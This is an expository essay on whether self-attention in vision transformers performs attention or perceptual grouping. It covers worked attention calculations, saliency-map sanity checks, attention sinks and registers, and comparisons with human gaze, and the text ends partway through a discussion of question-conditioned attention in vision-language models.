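Convolution seems to matter less than the argument suggests. In the 2023 study by Adeli and colleagues, convolutional networks grouped patches poorly however they had been trained. But in the 2026 study, a convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3 reached 86.7 per cent, while two trained with labels reached 60.0 and 67.4 per cent. All three had the same design, so the difference must come from training.

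The demand for symbols of identity and quantity comes from W. V. Quine, who thought that nobody could refer to objects without them. Burge thinks perception doesn't require them. He thinks animals and infants perceive bodies without being able to think "all" or "some", because their visual systems have the right constancies. People's grouping also depends on distance and texture, yet they still see dogs. If Burge is right, a vision model could fail Husserl's test for having the concept of a dog and still perceive a dog.

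## What self-attention computes on an image

In a vision transformer, self-attention is the operation that carries information from one patch to another. DINOv2 could not have told four identical cars apart without it. The formula looks like a way of sorting patches by resemblance, though what a trained model does with it depends on the weights. The name suggests instead that the model picks out some patches and neglects others, as a person picks out a coin on a floor.

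The term "attention" comes from machine translation. According to *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), early translation networks compressed each sentence into one list of numbers, which worked poorly for long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues let the network draw on a different mix of source words for each word it produced, and engineers called this mixing attention. Engineers later built transformers around it, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) applied the design to patches of an image.

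### From patches to tokens

*Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) uses a typical small model with 12 layers. Each patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, three for each pixel. The model multiplies these by a table of learned weights to produce a token of 384 numbers.

It then adds a second list of 384 numbers that depends only on the patch's position. Without this list, shuffling the patches of a photo would only shuffle the results, so self-attention could not distinguish a face from the same patches in random order. The model learns these position lists during training, and neighbouring patches end up with similar ones.

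The model also adds one token that does not stand for any patch, so a photo of 196 patches has 197 tokens. This *class token* starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. After the last layer, a classifier computes the image's label from the class token.

### Queries, keys and values

Let *X* be a table with one row for each token. The model multiplies it by three tables of learned weights:

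*Q* = *XW*₁, *K* = *XW*₂, *V* = *XW*₃.

Each token now has a *query* (its row in *Q*), a *key* (its row in *K*) and a *value* (its row in *V*). Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gives to every other token, and values are what the model mixes according to those weights. The formula is

output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*.

*QK*ᵀ is a table of scores. The score in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key, so the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The score is high when the lists point in the same direction.

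Each query and key has *d*ₖ entries. More entries tend to give larger dot products, and very large scores would make training difficult, so the model divides every score by √*d*ₖ.

The *softmax* turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the scaled score, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Multiplying by *V* then gives each token an average of all the values, weighted by its row. No weight is ever exactly zero, so any selection is a matter of degree.

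The model does this calculation in several parallel *heads*, each with its own weight tables. The small model has six heads in every layer, with queries and keys of 64 numbers, so it divides the scores by 8. The model combines the outputs of the heads and adds the result to the original tokens. A small network then processes each token separately, which completes the layer.

For a single photo, this model computes 197 × 197 weights in each of 72 heads, or about 2.8 million in all. An attention map usually shows one row from one head, or an average of several.

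### Two red patches and a green one

Suppose an image has three patches, two red and one green. Each red patch has the token (2, 0), and the green patch has (0, 2). For simplicity, each token serves as its own query, key and value, so *d*ₖ = 2.

The dot product of a red query and a red key is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, and exp(2.83) is about 16.9. A red query and a green key have a dot product of 0, and exp(0) = 1. Each red patch therefore gives a weight of 16.9/(16.9 + 16.9 + 1) = 0.486 to itself, the same to the other red patch, and 0.029 to the green one. The full table is:

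| | To first red | To second red | To green |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first red | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.029 |
| From second red | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.029 |
| From green | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.894 |
| Total received | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

The output is (1.94, 0.06) for each red patch and (0.21, 1.79) for the green one. Each red patch's output is mostly an average over the red patches, and the green patch's output comes mostly from the green patch itself.

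A person would probably notice the green patch first among the three, but it receives slightly less total weight than either red patch. The gap grows with the number of red patches. With 48 red patches and one green, the green patch receives a total of 0.32 and each red patch about 1.01. With these queries and keys, self-attention groups similar patches rather than singling out the one that differs.

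### The case for calling it grouping

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that real vision transformers behave in much the same way. They compare self-attention to *relaxation labelling*, a method Zucker described in 1978. A program gives every object in a scene some provisional labels, then repeatedly revises them to make them more compatible with the labels of neighbouring objects, until the labels settle. In a vision transformer, the patches are the objects and the features in a token are its labels. The dot product measures compatibility, and in the original design every patch is a neighbour of every other. Each layer revises the labels once, shifting each token towards the tokens most compatible with it.

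Zucker called such a process "Gestalt-like similarity grouping". Gestalt psychologists had proposed that people see parts as belonging together based on principles such as similarity, proximity and symmetry. Mehrani and Tsotsos think self-attention implements only the similarity principle.

They tested this on several versions of five kinds of vision transformer: ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT. They measured the output of the self-attention operation instead of its weights, because the output is what affects the later layers. Their first test used 1,800 synthetic images. Each had four rows of shapes, and the rows alternated between two groups that differed in hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. For each *channel*, meaning each position in the output list, they computed

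grouping index = |*A*₁ − *A*₂| / (*A*₁ + *A*₂),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the average outputs for the two groups. Averages of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, give an index of 0.2. In the base-size ViT, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for all six features, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. Almost all layers of the other models also scored clearly above zero. The shapes also had higher outputs than the background in the base-size ViT, but this advantage shrank steeply in later layers.

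The index is weaker evidence of grouping than it seems. It shows that the output differs between the two groups, but the tokens may have differed just as much before self-attention. In the example above, the first number starts at 2 for red and 0 for green, which gives an index of 1. After self-attention, the numbers are 1.94 and 0.21, and the index falls to 0.80. A layer that left every token unchanged would therefore score higher than one that grouped them. The formula supports the grouping claim more than the experiment does.

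### Finding the odd one out

Grouping does not rule out attention, so Mehrani and Tsotsos also tested whether the models highlight an item that stands out. They used 2,514 synthetic images, each with 49 items in a grid, one of which differed in colour, orientation or size. They averaged the self-attention output over all channels to get a single map. A program then checked whether the highest point of the map was on the odd item. If it wasn't, the program masked that point and moved to the next highest, to simulate an eye movement.

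For the base-size ViT, guessing would find the odd item within 15 of these steps 6 per cent of the time, and within 100 steps 40 per cent of the time. The model's maps did worse than guessing in most layers. Most of the other models also did no better than guessing, though all of them did better with colour than with orientation or size. Maps made from the whole token, after the model had added the self-attention output to it, generally did better than guessing. So the tokens contained usable information about the odd item, but the self-attention output did not highlight it.

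The models were tested on 2,001 natural photos, each showing a group of similar objects and one that differed. The highest value on the odd object was lower than the highest value on the others in every layer of every model, except for later layers of two BEiT models. The best convolutional model designed to predict what stands out had given the odd object a maximum 1.4 times that of the others. Mehrani and Tsotsos concluded that "attention" is a misnomer for what vision transformers do.

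Averaging over channels is a questionable way to measure salience, however. In the three-patch example, the outputs (1.94, 0.06) and (0.21, 1.79) both average 1, so the map would be flat even though either channel alone separates red from green. Real outputs can also be negative, so a strong response in one channel may cancel a strong response in another. The poor results show only that the odd item does not produce a larger average output, and the operation may still process it differently from the other items.

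### When queries and keys differ

The example made each token's query the same as its key, but a trained model learns separate weights for the two. With different weights, the same formula can pick out the odd patch. Suppose the model learns a query table that swaps the two numbers in each token. A red patch then has the query (0, 2) and the key (2, 0). Its query matches the green key, so each red patch gives 0.894 to the green patch and 0.053 to each red one. The green patch receives a total of 1.82 and each red patch 0.59. In the grid of 49 patches, the green one receives 12.5 and each red one 0.76. The same would happen to a single red patch among green ones.

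Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, investigated which kind of weights trained models have. Before scaling, the score for tokens *x* and *y* is

*x* *W*₁*W*₂ᵀ *y*ᵀ,

so it depends only on the product of the query and key tables. (The probe that Li and colleagues used to test for objects has the same form.) Any such product can be written as a sum of pairs of directions *u*ₙ and *v*ₙ, each with a strength σₙ:

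score = Σₙ σₙ (*x* · *u*ₙ)(*v*ₙ · *y*).

A token that points along *u*ₙ gives a high score to tokens that point along *v*ₙ. If the two directions are the same, it gives a high score to tokens that point the same way it does. Pan and colleagues averaged the cosine of the angle between the two directions over all pairs, weighting stronger pairs more heavily. The average is 1 for the original example and 0 for the version with swapped queries.

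Across 16 models, the average was high in early layers and tended to fall in deeper ones, sometimes to zero. In models trained without labels and those that learned from another model, it often rose again in the last few layers. Pan and colleagues suggest that filling in missing patches rewards agreement between tokens, whereas classification rewards gathering information from different parts of a scene. One model fits this explanation particularly well. After learning to fill in missing patches, it favoured similar tokens in its last layers, but this preference disappeared when researchers trained it further to classify images.

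*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the same fall with depth in DINOv2 and in a transformer trained with labels. It also separates each token into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the image. In both models, most of the interaction between queries and keys involved image content, alone or together with position. DINOv2 combined content and position more than the other model did.

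Pan and colleagues also measured where the weights went in the same 2,001 photos that Mehrani and Tsotsos had used. They chose one patch on the odd object and one on a similar object, then added up the weight that each gave to objects of its own kind, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, objects of the same kind received the most weight in early layers, and the other regions received more in deeper layers. Unlike the results of comparing directions, some of this shift might only mean that the weights became more even, because a large background receives a large share of evenly spread weight.

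These results are good evidence against the claim that self-attention only groups similar things, but they are not evidence that it picks out the odd one. Pan and colleagues combined the attention weight from the odd object to the others with the weight from the others to the odd object, and only the weight from the others would make the odd object stand out. A patch that draws on the background may just be gathering context, as when a grey patch gets information from the road around it and the model comes to represent the patch as part of a car.

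*Rethinking Query-Key Pairwise Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes a formula that would come closer to a fixed measure of importance. It removes the queries, so that a patch's weight depends on its own key and not on how well it matches another patch. The paper compares this to how salient features stand out in human vision. However, a patch stands out to a person because it differs from its surroundings. If the formula gave green a higher score than red, a single red patch among green ones would get less weight than its neighbours, unless earlier layers had already put information about the surroundings into the keys.

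### What individual heads do

Some heads weight patches by position, whatever the patches contain. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2023) found heads that give weight to the patch next to the current one, in models trained in several different ways. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes four such heads in the first two layers of one model, which linked each patch to its neighbour on the left, right, top or bottom. Other heads matched patches with similar content, by colour or by the angle of a pattern.

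Averaging over heads can hide such differences. Yamamoto and colleagues showed video clips to vision transformers, took the highest point of each head's class-token map as the head's "gaze", and compared these points with where people looked. In models trained with DINO, the self-supervised method behind DINOv2, the heads of later layers fell into three groups. About 20 per cent focused on key points such as a character's eyes, much as people did. Another 60 per cent covered whole figures, and the remaining 20 per cent mostly covered the background.

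Mehrani and Tsotsos tested no models trained with DINO, so they may have missed heads like these. But Yamamoto and colleagues based their main comparison on the heads that came closest to human gaze, which makes a good match more likely. They also used scenes with people and animals rather than grids with one odd item. A head may find eyes because they look distinctive, and it might not single out a green square among red ones.

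Averaging over images can also hide what heads do. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averaged each head's attention map in DINOv2 over a large set of photos, and most of the 16 averaged maps favoured the centre. But within a single photo, different heads attended to different content.

Heads specialise more for some properties than for others. Adeli and colleagues compared the 12 heads in the last layer of DINOv3 and found that the similarity between patches of the same object was about the same in every head. Object grouping seems to be spread across the whole layer, even if a few heads select particular things.

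A patch can receive a large total weight without showing anything important. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a few tokens in a large version of CLIP that receive a large share of the weight from all the other tokens in layers 11 to 13. A picture of these weights would make such tokens look like the centre of attention wherever they were.

### Newer models and odd items

The models in the 2023 experiments are several generations old. Newer models have done better on related tests, but those tests don't measure what self-attention highlights.

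Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on picking the odd one out of three coloured marks and scored the answers against human judgements of colour similarity. For the 15 models that only encode images, a program compared the three encodings and chose the mark outside the most similar pair. DINOv2 did best among these. Eight of the 23 commercial vision-language models did better than DINOv2, but only three of the seven smaller open ones did better than guessing.

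DINOv2's result shows that its encodings reflect similarities between colours in a fairly human way. The result doesn't show that DINOv2 selects the odd mark, because the model encoded each mark separately and the program compared them. The commercial models had to find the odd mark themselves, but their developers don't publish the weights, so we can't tell what part self-attention played.

Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, used the same two sets of images as Mehrani and Tsotsos. They asked vision-language models to name the features, such as colour or size, that distinguished one object from the rest. Scores were out of 100, with penalties for both wrong and missing features. GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the synthetic images and 47.6 on the photos, while Claude Sonnet scored 86.7 and 48.2. Several newer versions of both models have since been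 released.

Many of the objects in the photos differed in several ways at once, so the models' low scores more likely came from trouble naming exactly the right features than from failing to notice the odd object. When Dahou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the coordinates of the odd object, its score on photos hardly changed, at 47.3. Drawing a red box around the object lowered the score to 42.6. These hints should have helped if the main problem had been finding the object.

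### The feed-forward argument

Mehrani and Tsotsos also argue from the models' architecture, independently of how well the models find odd items. A vision transformer that only receives an image is *feed-forward*, meaning that signals pass from each layer to the next and never return to an earlier one. Human attention also involves feedback and depends on goals and expectations. Someone looking for their keys attends to different things on a desk than someone looking for a pen. So a vision transformer can at most have bottom-up attention. The models also failed a standard test of bottom-up attention, which is to find an item that stands out.

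These models lack both feedback and a current task, and the argument tends to treat the two together. The lack of feedback matters less than it may seem. By the second layer, every token can contain information from the whole image, so the attention weights in later layers can depend on what earlier layers found anywhere in it. Also, a network with feedback that runs for ten rounds can be converted into a feed-forward network with ten copies of its layers that gives exactly the same result. If the first network had attention, it would be strange to deny it to the second merely because it uses copies of the layers instead of repeating them.

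Tsotsos has also argued that purely feed-forward vision faces a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially, and that people use attention to keep it manageable. That is a reason to expect feed-forward models to have limits, but it doesn't rule out that what they do within those limits is attention.

The lack of a current task is harder to dismiss. Training builds a task into the weights, and that task affects what self-attention does, as the change from filling in patches to classifying images showed. But after training, the model processes a given photo the same way every time, whereas a person can search the same scene for the keys now and the pen a minute later. This supports the conclusion that an image-only vision transformer has no top-down attention, whatever its self-attention weights look like.

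### Adding a prompt or a loop

A text prompt can supply the missing task without any feedback between layers. In a typical vision-language model, the question's tokens have their own queries, which the language model compares with the keys of the image tokens. "What colour is the car?" and "Is anyone on the roof?" can therefore produce different attention weights over the same photo.

This top-down influence is limited because the image network has usually finished processing the image before the question has any effect. The question can then change how the language model uses the image tokens, but not how the image network produced them. If the image network discarded the information about a small coin on the floor, for example, asking about the coin would not recover it.

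Most heads in a vision-language model do not seem to select anything in the image. *Gaze Heads* (2026) scored each of the 1,152 heads in one such model on how closely its attention weights followed the part of a picture that the model was describing. Most heads scored 0.05 or less, because they gave nearly all their weight to text or spread it thinly over the image. A few scored above 0.5, mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36. In this kind of model, each word produced also becomes part of the input for the next.

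Researchers have also added loops to models that receive only images. *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction* (2022) replaces self-attention with a module that repeats its calculation. On about 1,000 photos, the module's maps matched where 15 people had looked more closely than ordinary self-attention maps did, and they put less emphasis on irrelevant background. The loop made the model's attention more like human bottom-up attention, but it did not give the model a task. In *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026), the model processes an image in a series of glimpses and carries some tokens from each glimpse to the next.

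A loop can also turn grouping into something closer to attention. The algorithm in *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* spreads step by step from a dot to similar patches. Grouping and attention therefore need not be alternatives. But the spreading needs a starting point, which the researchers chose in this experiment by placing the dot.

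## What saliency and attention maps show

Several programs could have produced the heat map over the dog in the photograph, and what the map means depends on which one did. People often call such a picture a saliency map, but "saliency" has two meanings.

In the older sense, something is salient if it stands out from its surroundings. In 1998 Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur built a model of how the salient parts of a scene attract people's attention. It uses hand-designed filters to compare the colour, brightness and orientation of each place with those of the area around it, and combines the differences into a single map without labelling anything in the scene. The highest point on the map is where the model predicts someone will look first.

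In the newer sense, part of an image is salient if a particular model's output depends on it. Suppose a photo shows a husky on snow beside a red ball, and a classifier labels it "wolf" because of the snow. The snow is salient in this sense, even though the ball stands out more, because the ball makes no difference to the label. We should therefore test maps of what stands out against people's eye movements, and test maps of what a model depends on by changing the image and seeing how the output changes.

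### Three ways to make a map

The simplest map of what an output depends on uses the gradient. Let *F* be the model's score for a class such as "wolf", and let *x* be the value of a pixel. The map shows

*M* = |∂*F*/∂*x*|

for every pixel. The calculation resembles the one used in training, except that the program varies the pixels and not the weights. It answers the question: if this pixel changed very slightly, how much would the score for "wolf" change? The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so a bright area may count for "wolf" or against it.

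The effects of slight changes can also be misleading. Suppose the score rises with the amount of snow but levels off once snow covers a third of the picture. If snow covers two thirds, changing it slightly has almost no effect, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though removing all the snow would change the label. The integrated gradients method addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photo.

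*Grad-CAM* uses a late layer of the network, where each feature *k* has a strength *A*ᵏᵢⱼ at each place in a coarse grid, often seven by seven. It first averages the gradient for each feature over all *Z* places in the grid, then adds up the features at each place, weighted by those averages:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*F*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

*M*ᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ).

Suppose the average gradient is 2 for a snow feature and −1 for a collar feature. A place with a snow strength of 3 and no collar gets 6. A place with a collar strength of 2 and no snow gets −2, which the formula replaces with 0. The collar therefore doesn't appear on the "wolf" map, even though it lowered the score for "wolf".

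Grad-CAM instead estimates roughly how much the score would fall if the features at a given place were missing from a late layer. The estimate is exact, apart from the negative values, when the network averages each feature over the grid and computes the score as a weighted sum of the averages. But a feature at one place in a late layer can depend on a large part of the photo, so removing it is not the same as covering that place in the photo.

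*Attention rollout* works only for transformers. Let *A*ₗ be the table of self-attention weights in layer *l*, averaged over its heads, and let *I* be the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. Starting from *R*₀ = *I*, the program computes

*R*ₗ = ½(*A*ₗ + *I*)*R*ₗ₋₁

for each layer. The identity matrix is there because each layer adds the output of self-attention to the original tokens. The map is the row of the final table that belongs to the class token.

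For example, suppose a two-layer model has a class token, a snow patch and a dog patch. In the first layer, the snow patch gives 0.8 of its weight to the dog patch and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token gives 0.9 to the snow patch and 0.1 to the dog patch. A map of the second layer alone would make the snow look nine times as important as the dog. Rollout gives 0.27 to the snow and 0.23 to the dog, because much of what the snow patch passed on came from the dog patch.

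Rollout calculates how much of the final class token would come from each patch if the layers only mixed tokens in these proportions. Real layers also transform the tokens, which rollout ignores. The formula doesn't include a class score either, so an image's map is the same for "wolf" as for "dog".

A more direct method is to slide a grey square across the photo and record how far the score falls at each position. But photos with grey squares are unlike the training images, so the score may fall because of the square itself and not because of what it hides.

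### Maps of models with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a map can be misleading even when it highlights the right object, though people tend to trust such maps. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised over 95 per cent of the labels but could only guess on new images. If a map shows what a model has learned, it should look quite different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

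The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

Some saliency methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising the top layers scrambled the positive and negative values in these maps almost at once but left the outline of a bird in the photo visible. With a white digit on a black background, the outline remains because the black pixels have a value of zero. The product there is zero for any weights, so the map traces the digit whatever the network has learned.

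Later studies found that whether a method passes the weight test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on chest X-rays, according to *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). It also passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. If a picture shows a single object on a plain background, even an untrained network's output may depend mostly on that object, so accurate maps for the trained and untrained networks could look alike. Failing the test on such pictures therefore doesn't prove that a method is bad.

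*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Researchers still use the tests, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, treats the weight test only as a complement to other evidence.

### Whether the highlighted regions matter

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Researchers often test this by removing patches in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the prediction should degrade quickly when they remove the highest-ranked patches first and slowly when they remove the lowest-ranked first.

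*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) did this with all 196 patches of each image, blacking them out one by one. The score was the area under the curve for removing the least important patches first, minus the area for removing the most important first. A random ranking should score about zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, attention rollout scored 0.27, and the best method, which the paper introduced, scored 0.38. On a two-class task, the scores were 0.15 and 0.46. Attention weights therefore contain some information about what the output depends on, but less than the maps that also use gradients. The exact scores are less informative because they depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them and which class's score the researchers track.

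Another common test checks whether a map falls on the labelled object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight models, using 1,000 photos. In one version of the test, a method succeeded if the peak of its map lay inside a rectangle around the object. Grad-CAM succeeded every time on one transformer, but a random point would have succeeded 61 per cent of the time, because the objects were large and central. Rollout succeeded 64 per cent of the time. Another version measured how much of each map lay within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM then scored 51 per cent on the same transformer, and no method tested this way exceeded 60 per cent on any model.

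The best method for one model was often not the best for another. The rectangle test's rankings of the methods had an average correlation of only 0.35 between models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Good results on one kind of network are therefore not enough reason to choose a method for another.

Testing whether a map highlights the object also assumes that the model relies on the object, which is often what we want to find out. The wolf classifier relies on snow, so a faithful map of it would fail this test, and an unfaithful map that outlined the husky would pass.

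It can be hard to tell why a map misses the relevant part of an image. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained 11 models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. Given one X-ray with the condition and one without, the models scored the first higher 77 to 87 per cent of the time. The researchers then took the highest-ranked pixels from each map, matching the number of pixels in the region that experts had marked. Only about 1 to 3 per cent of these pixels fell inside the region. Since the region covered 1.4 per cent of the average image, random maps would have done about as well. The models may have used clues elsewhere in the X-ray, as Cedro and Chlebus suggest, or the maps may have missed what the models used. The test was also strict because the marked regions were so small.

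### Whether attention weights explain the output

An attention map seems more direct than a gradient map because the model uses the attention weights in its calculation. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* states the common view that the weights show "which positions the model considers relevant". Researchers working on language disputed this view in 2019.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace examined networks that classified texts and answered questions about them. They found that the attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient measures of which words mattered. They could also replace a network's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same output. They argued that attention weights do not explain an answer if quite different weights would have led to the same one.

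Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter pointed out in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that training could produce a network that used such weights throughout. They also argued that an explanation can be useful even if others are possible. For some of the tasks, they found that equal weights on all words worked about as well as learned ones, so those tasks could provide little evidence for or against attention as an explanation.

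Both findings make sense given how self-attention works. Each token receives a sum of values multiplied by weights, so a patch with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value is close to zero. If two snow patches have the same value, swapping their weights of 0.8 and 0.1 does not change the result. The weights describe a real step in the calculation, but we also need the values and the later layers to know what difference that step made.

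Vision transformers provided a more surprising reason for caution. In 2024 Timothée Darcet and colleagues reported that several large models had a few tokens with unusually large values, typically in uninformative places such as plain background. These tokens received a lot of attention weight. Probes identified the main object in a photo more accurately from one of these tokens than from an ordinary patch token, but recovered the patch's position and pixels less accurately. The researchers concluded that the models were reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they gave the models extra tokens, called *registers*, to store this information, the attention maps became much cleaner.

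*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large values to a small set of neurons and moved their activity to an extra token outside the image, without retraining the model. The maps became cleaner again, and the model performed about as well as models trained with registers. Since the photo and the trained weights stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the content of the background patches was not the reason they had received attention weight.

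*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) still reports this problem, and calls background patches "rogue" when they receive more of the class token's attention than any patch of the object does. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) adds that tokens like these often reflect structured computation and are not mere artefacts. Registers don't remove the concentration of attention weight, because they can attract it themselves, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes. When they do, a map that shows only the patches looks cleaner partly because it leaves out the weight on the registers.

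So a bright patch of sky on an attention map doesn't mean that the model is using information about the sky, because the token at that position may by then carry information about the dog. Covering the sky might make little difference to the label, because the model could store the same information in another plain patch.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

To compare attention maps with human gaze, Yamamoto and colleagues trained 36 vision transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers, half with labels and half with DINO, on the same 1.28 million photos. They then gave the models a 77-second video, one frame at a time. An earlier study had recorded the eye movements of 104 people watching it, 27 of whom were adults with typical development.

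The researchers treated the peak of each head's map as its gaze and measured the distance between pairs of gazes at each moment of the video. From these distances, they calculated how far each person and each head was from the typical human pattern. The five best heads of the 12-layer DINO models did not differ significantly from the 27 adults. Heads from the models trained with labels were much further from the human pattern, as was a later saliency model in the tradition of Itti, Koch and Niebur. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the heads and the adults were the same, and these were the best five of each model's 72 heads. The result is still notable because none of the models had learned from gaze data.

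In a second set of 200 clips, which 63 other adults had watched, the match between the attention heads and human gaze held up for drama, weakened for cartoons and was worst for nature films. The older kind of saliency model matched human gaze more closely on nature films than it had before. The heads that best matched human gaze spent 92 per cent of the time on faces, compared with 65 per cent for the adults. In a six-second conversation between two boys, the adults switched between the faces four times, while the heads mostly stayed on the same boy. The models processed each frame separately, so they had no information about motion, such as moving lips.

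These heads also singled out the odd item in artificial displays, where it differed from the others in colour, size, shape, orientation or texture. Yamamoto and colleagues illustrated this with only five displays and did not measure a success rate. Mehrani and Tsotsos had found that self-attention in other models generally failed to single out the odd item.

They gave the same displays to three networks other researchers had trained to predict human gaze. These networks had matched the adults well on every kind of video, but they did not respond to the odd items. Predicting where people look in videos is therefore weak evidence that a model selects things as people do.

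The University of Osaka's *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision* introduces the study with the question, "Can machines ever see the world as we see it?" The study can't answer that, because two systems can pick the same place for different reasons. People often look at faces to follow what is going on. Yamamoto and colleagues speculate that DINO models came to detect faces because nearly half of their training photos contained a human or animal face, which made a face's presence very informative about a photo. A shared location also doesn't show whether an attention head responds to the boy, his face or a pair of dark spots on a light background. Adeli and colleagues' two-dot test is more informative about objects, because the task is to judge whether two places belong to the same object.

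Some researchers train models to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Thomas Fel and colleagues (2022) used maps from an online game in which players marked the parts that mattered for recognising the object. They found that the most accurate of 84 existing networks had become less like people in what they relied on. They then added a term to the training loss that penalised differences between a network's gradient map and the human map. This improved both the network's agreement with people and its accuracy.

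*Teacher Generated Spatial Attention Labels Boost Robustness and Accuracy of Contrastive Models* (2023) describes a "teacher" network that learned to predict human attention. Because human attention data are expensive to collect, the network was used to produce maps for many more images. A self-supervised model that learned to predict these maps as an extra task became more accurate and robust at classification.

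Training a model so that its gradient maps match human attention maps changes which parts of the image its predicted label is sensitive to. Training it to predict where people attend doesn't necessarily change this, because the model could predict attention well and still use other parts of the image for the label. In both cases, researchers trained the model to agree with people, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that it sees as people do.

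### From a region to an object

When a map highlights the dog, people may move from "the output depends on this region" to "the model is directed at this dog". Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends a more modest reading of such maps. He discusses a real counterpart of the wolf classifier, a model that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues found was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. Zerilli interprets this as something like a belief that snow in an image indicates a wolf. He does not claim that networks literally have beliefs but, following Dennett, thinks we can attribute something that plays the role of a belief if this helps us predict what the network will do.

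That is enough to reject the classifier's reason for choosing "wolf", which is Zerilli's main concern. But a map may not even show which belief to attribute. A network that associates wolves with snow could produce the same map as one that associates them with any large white area, but the two would give different answers for a husky on white sand.

To conclude that the model is directed at the dog, we need at least these further premises:

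1. **The map is faithful.** The output must really depend on the highlighted region, in the way that the method is supposed to measure. Removing the region should change the output, and not only because the altered image looks strange.
2. **The region matters because of the dog.** The same pixels also contain fur, a collar and a certain shade of brown. To separate these, researchers could change the collar and keep the dog, or replace the dog with a brown rug.
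3. **Some state of the model represents the dog.** The state needs conditions under which it would be wrong. A map can't supply these, because it can only highlight what is in the image. When the classifier labels a husky "wolf", there is no wolf to highlight, even if the model is in a state that represents one.
4. **The output depends on the dog through that state.** A model might represent the dog in one set of activations and get the label from another. Researchers would have to change the state and see whether the output followed.
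5. **The model selects the dog.** The model must favour the dog over other things in the photo, which a network that averages every pixel would not do.
6. **The directedness belongs to the model.** The model itself, and not just the people who read its maps and labels, must be directed at the dog.

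## Direction by a task and by choosing where to look

A fixed image classifier shown a photo of a husky on snow can't favour the dog or the snow depending on what someone asks, and it can't move closer to either. Vision-language models can receive a task in words, and some can also choose which part of an image to process next. Either ability might let a model select the dog for a reason that depends on the situation, and not only because training made dogs important to the output.

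### What a question changes

In a typical vision-language model, a question can't change how the image network processes a picture, but it can change what the language model uses from that network's output. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues studied this in several models in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025). One was LLaVA-1.5, an open model that divides each picture into 576 patches and feeds the image tokens to its language model, followed by the question tokens.

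In this kind of language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The image tokens come before the question, so the question can't affect them in any layer. If the question came first, it could affect them.

To measure the question's effect, Zhang and colleagues needed to discount patches that receive a large attention weight whatever the task. They compared each patch's weight for the question with its weight when the model was told to write a general description of the picture:

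*r*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ(question) / *a*ᵢ(general description).

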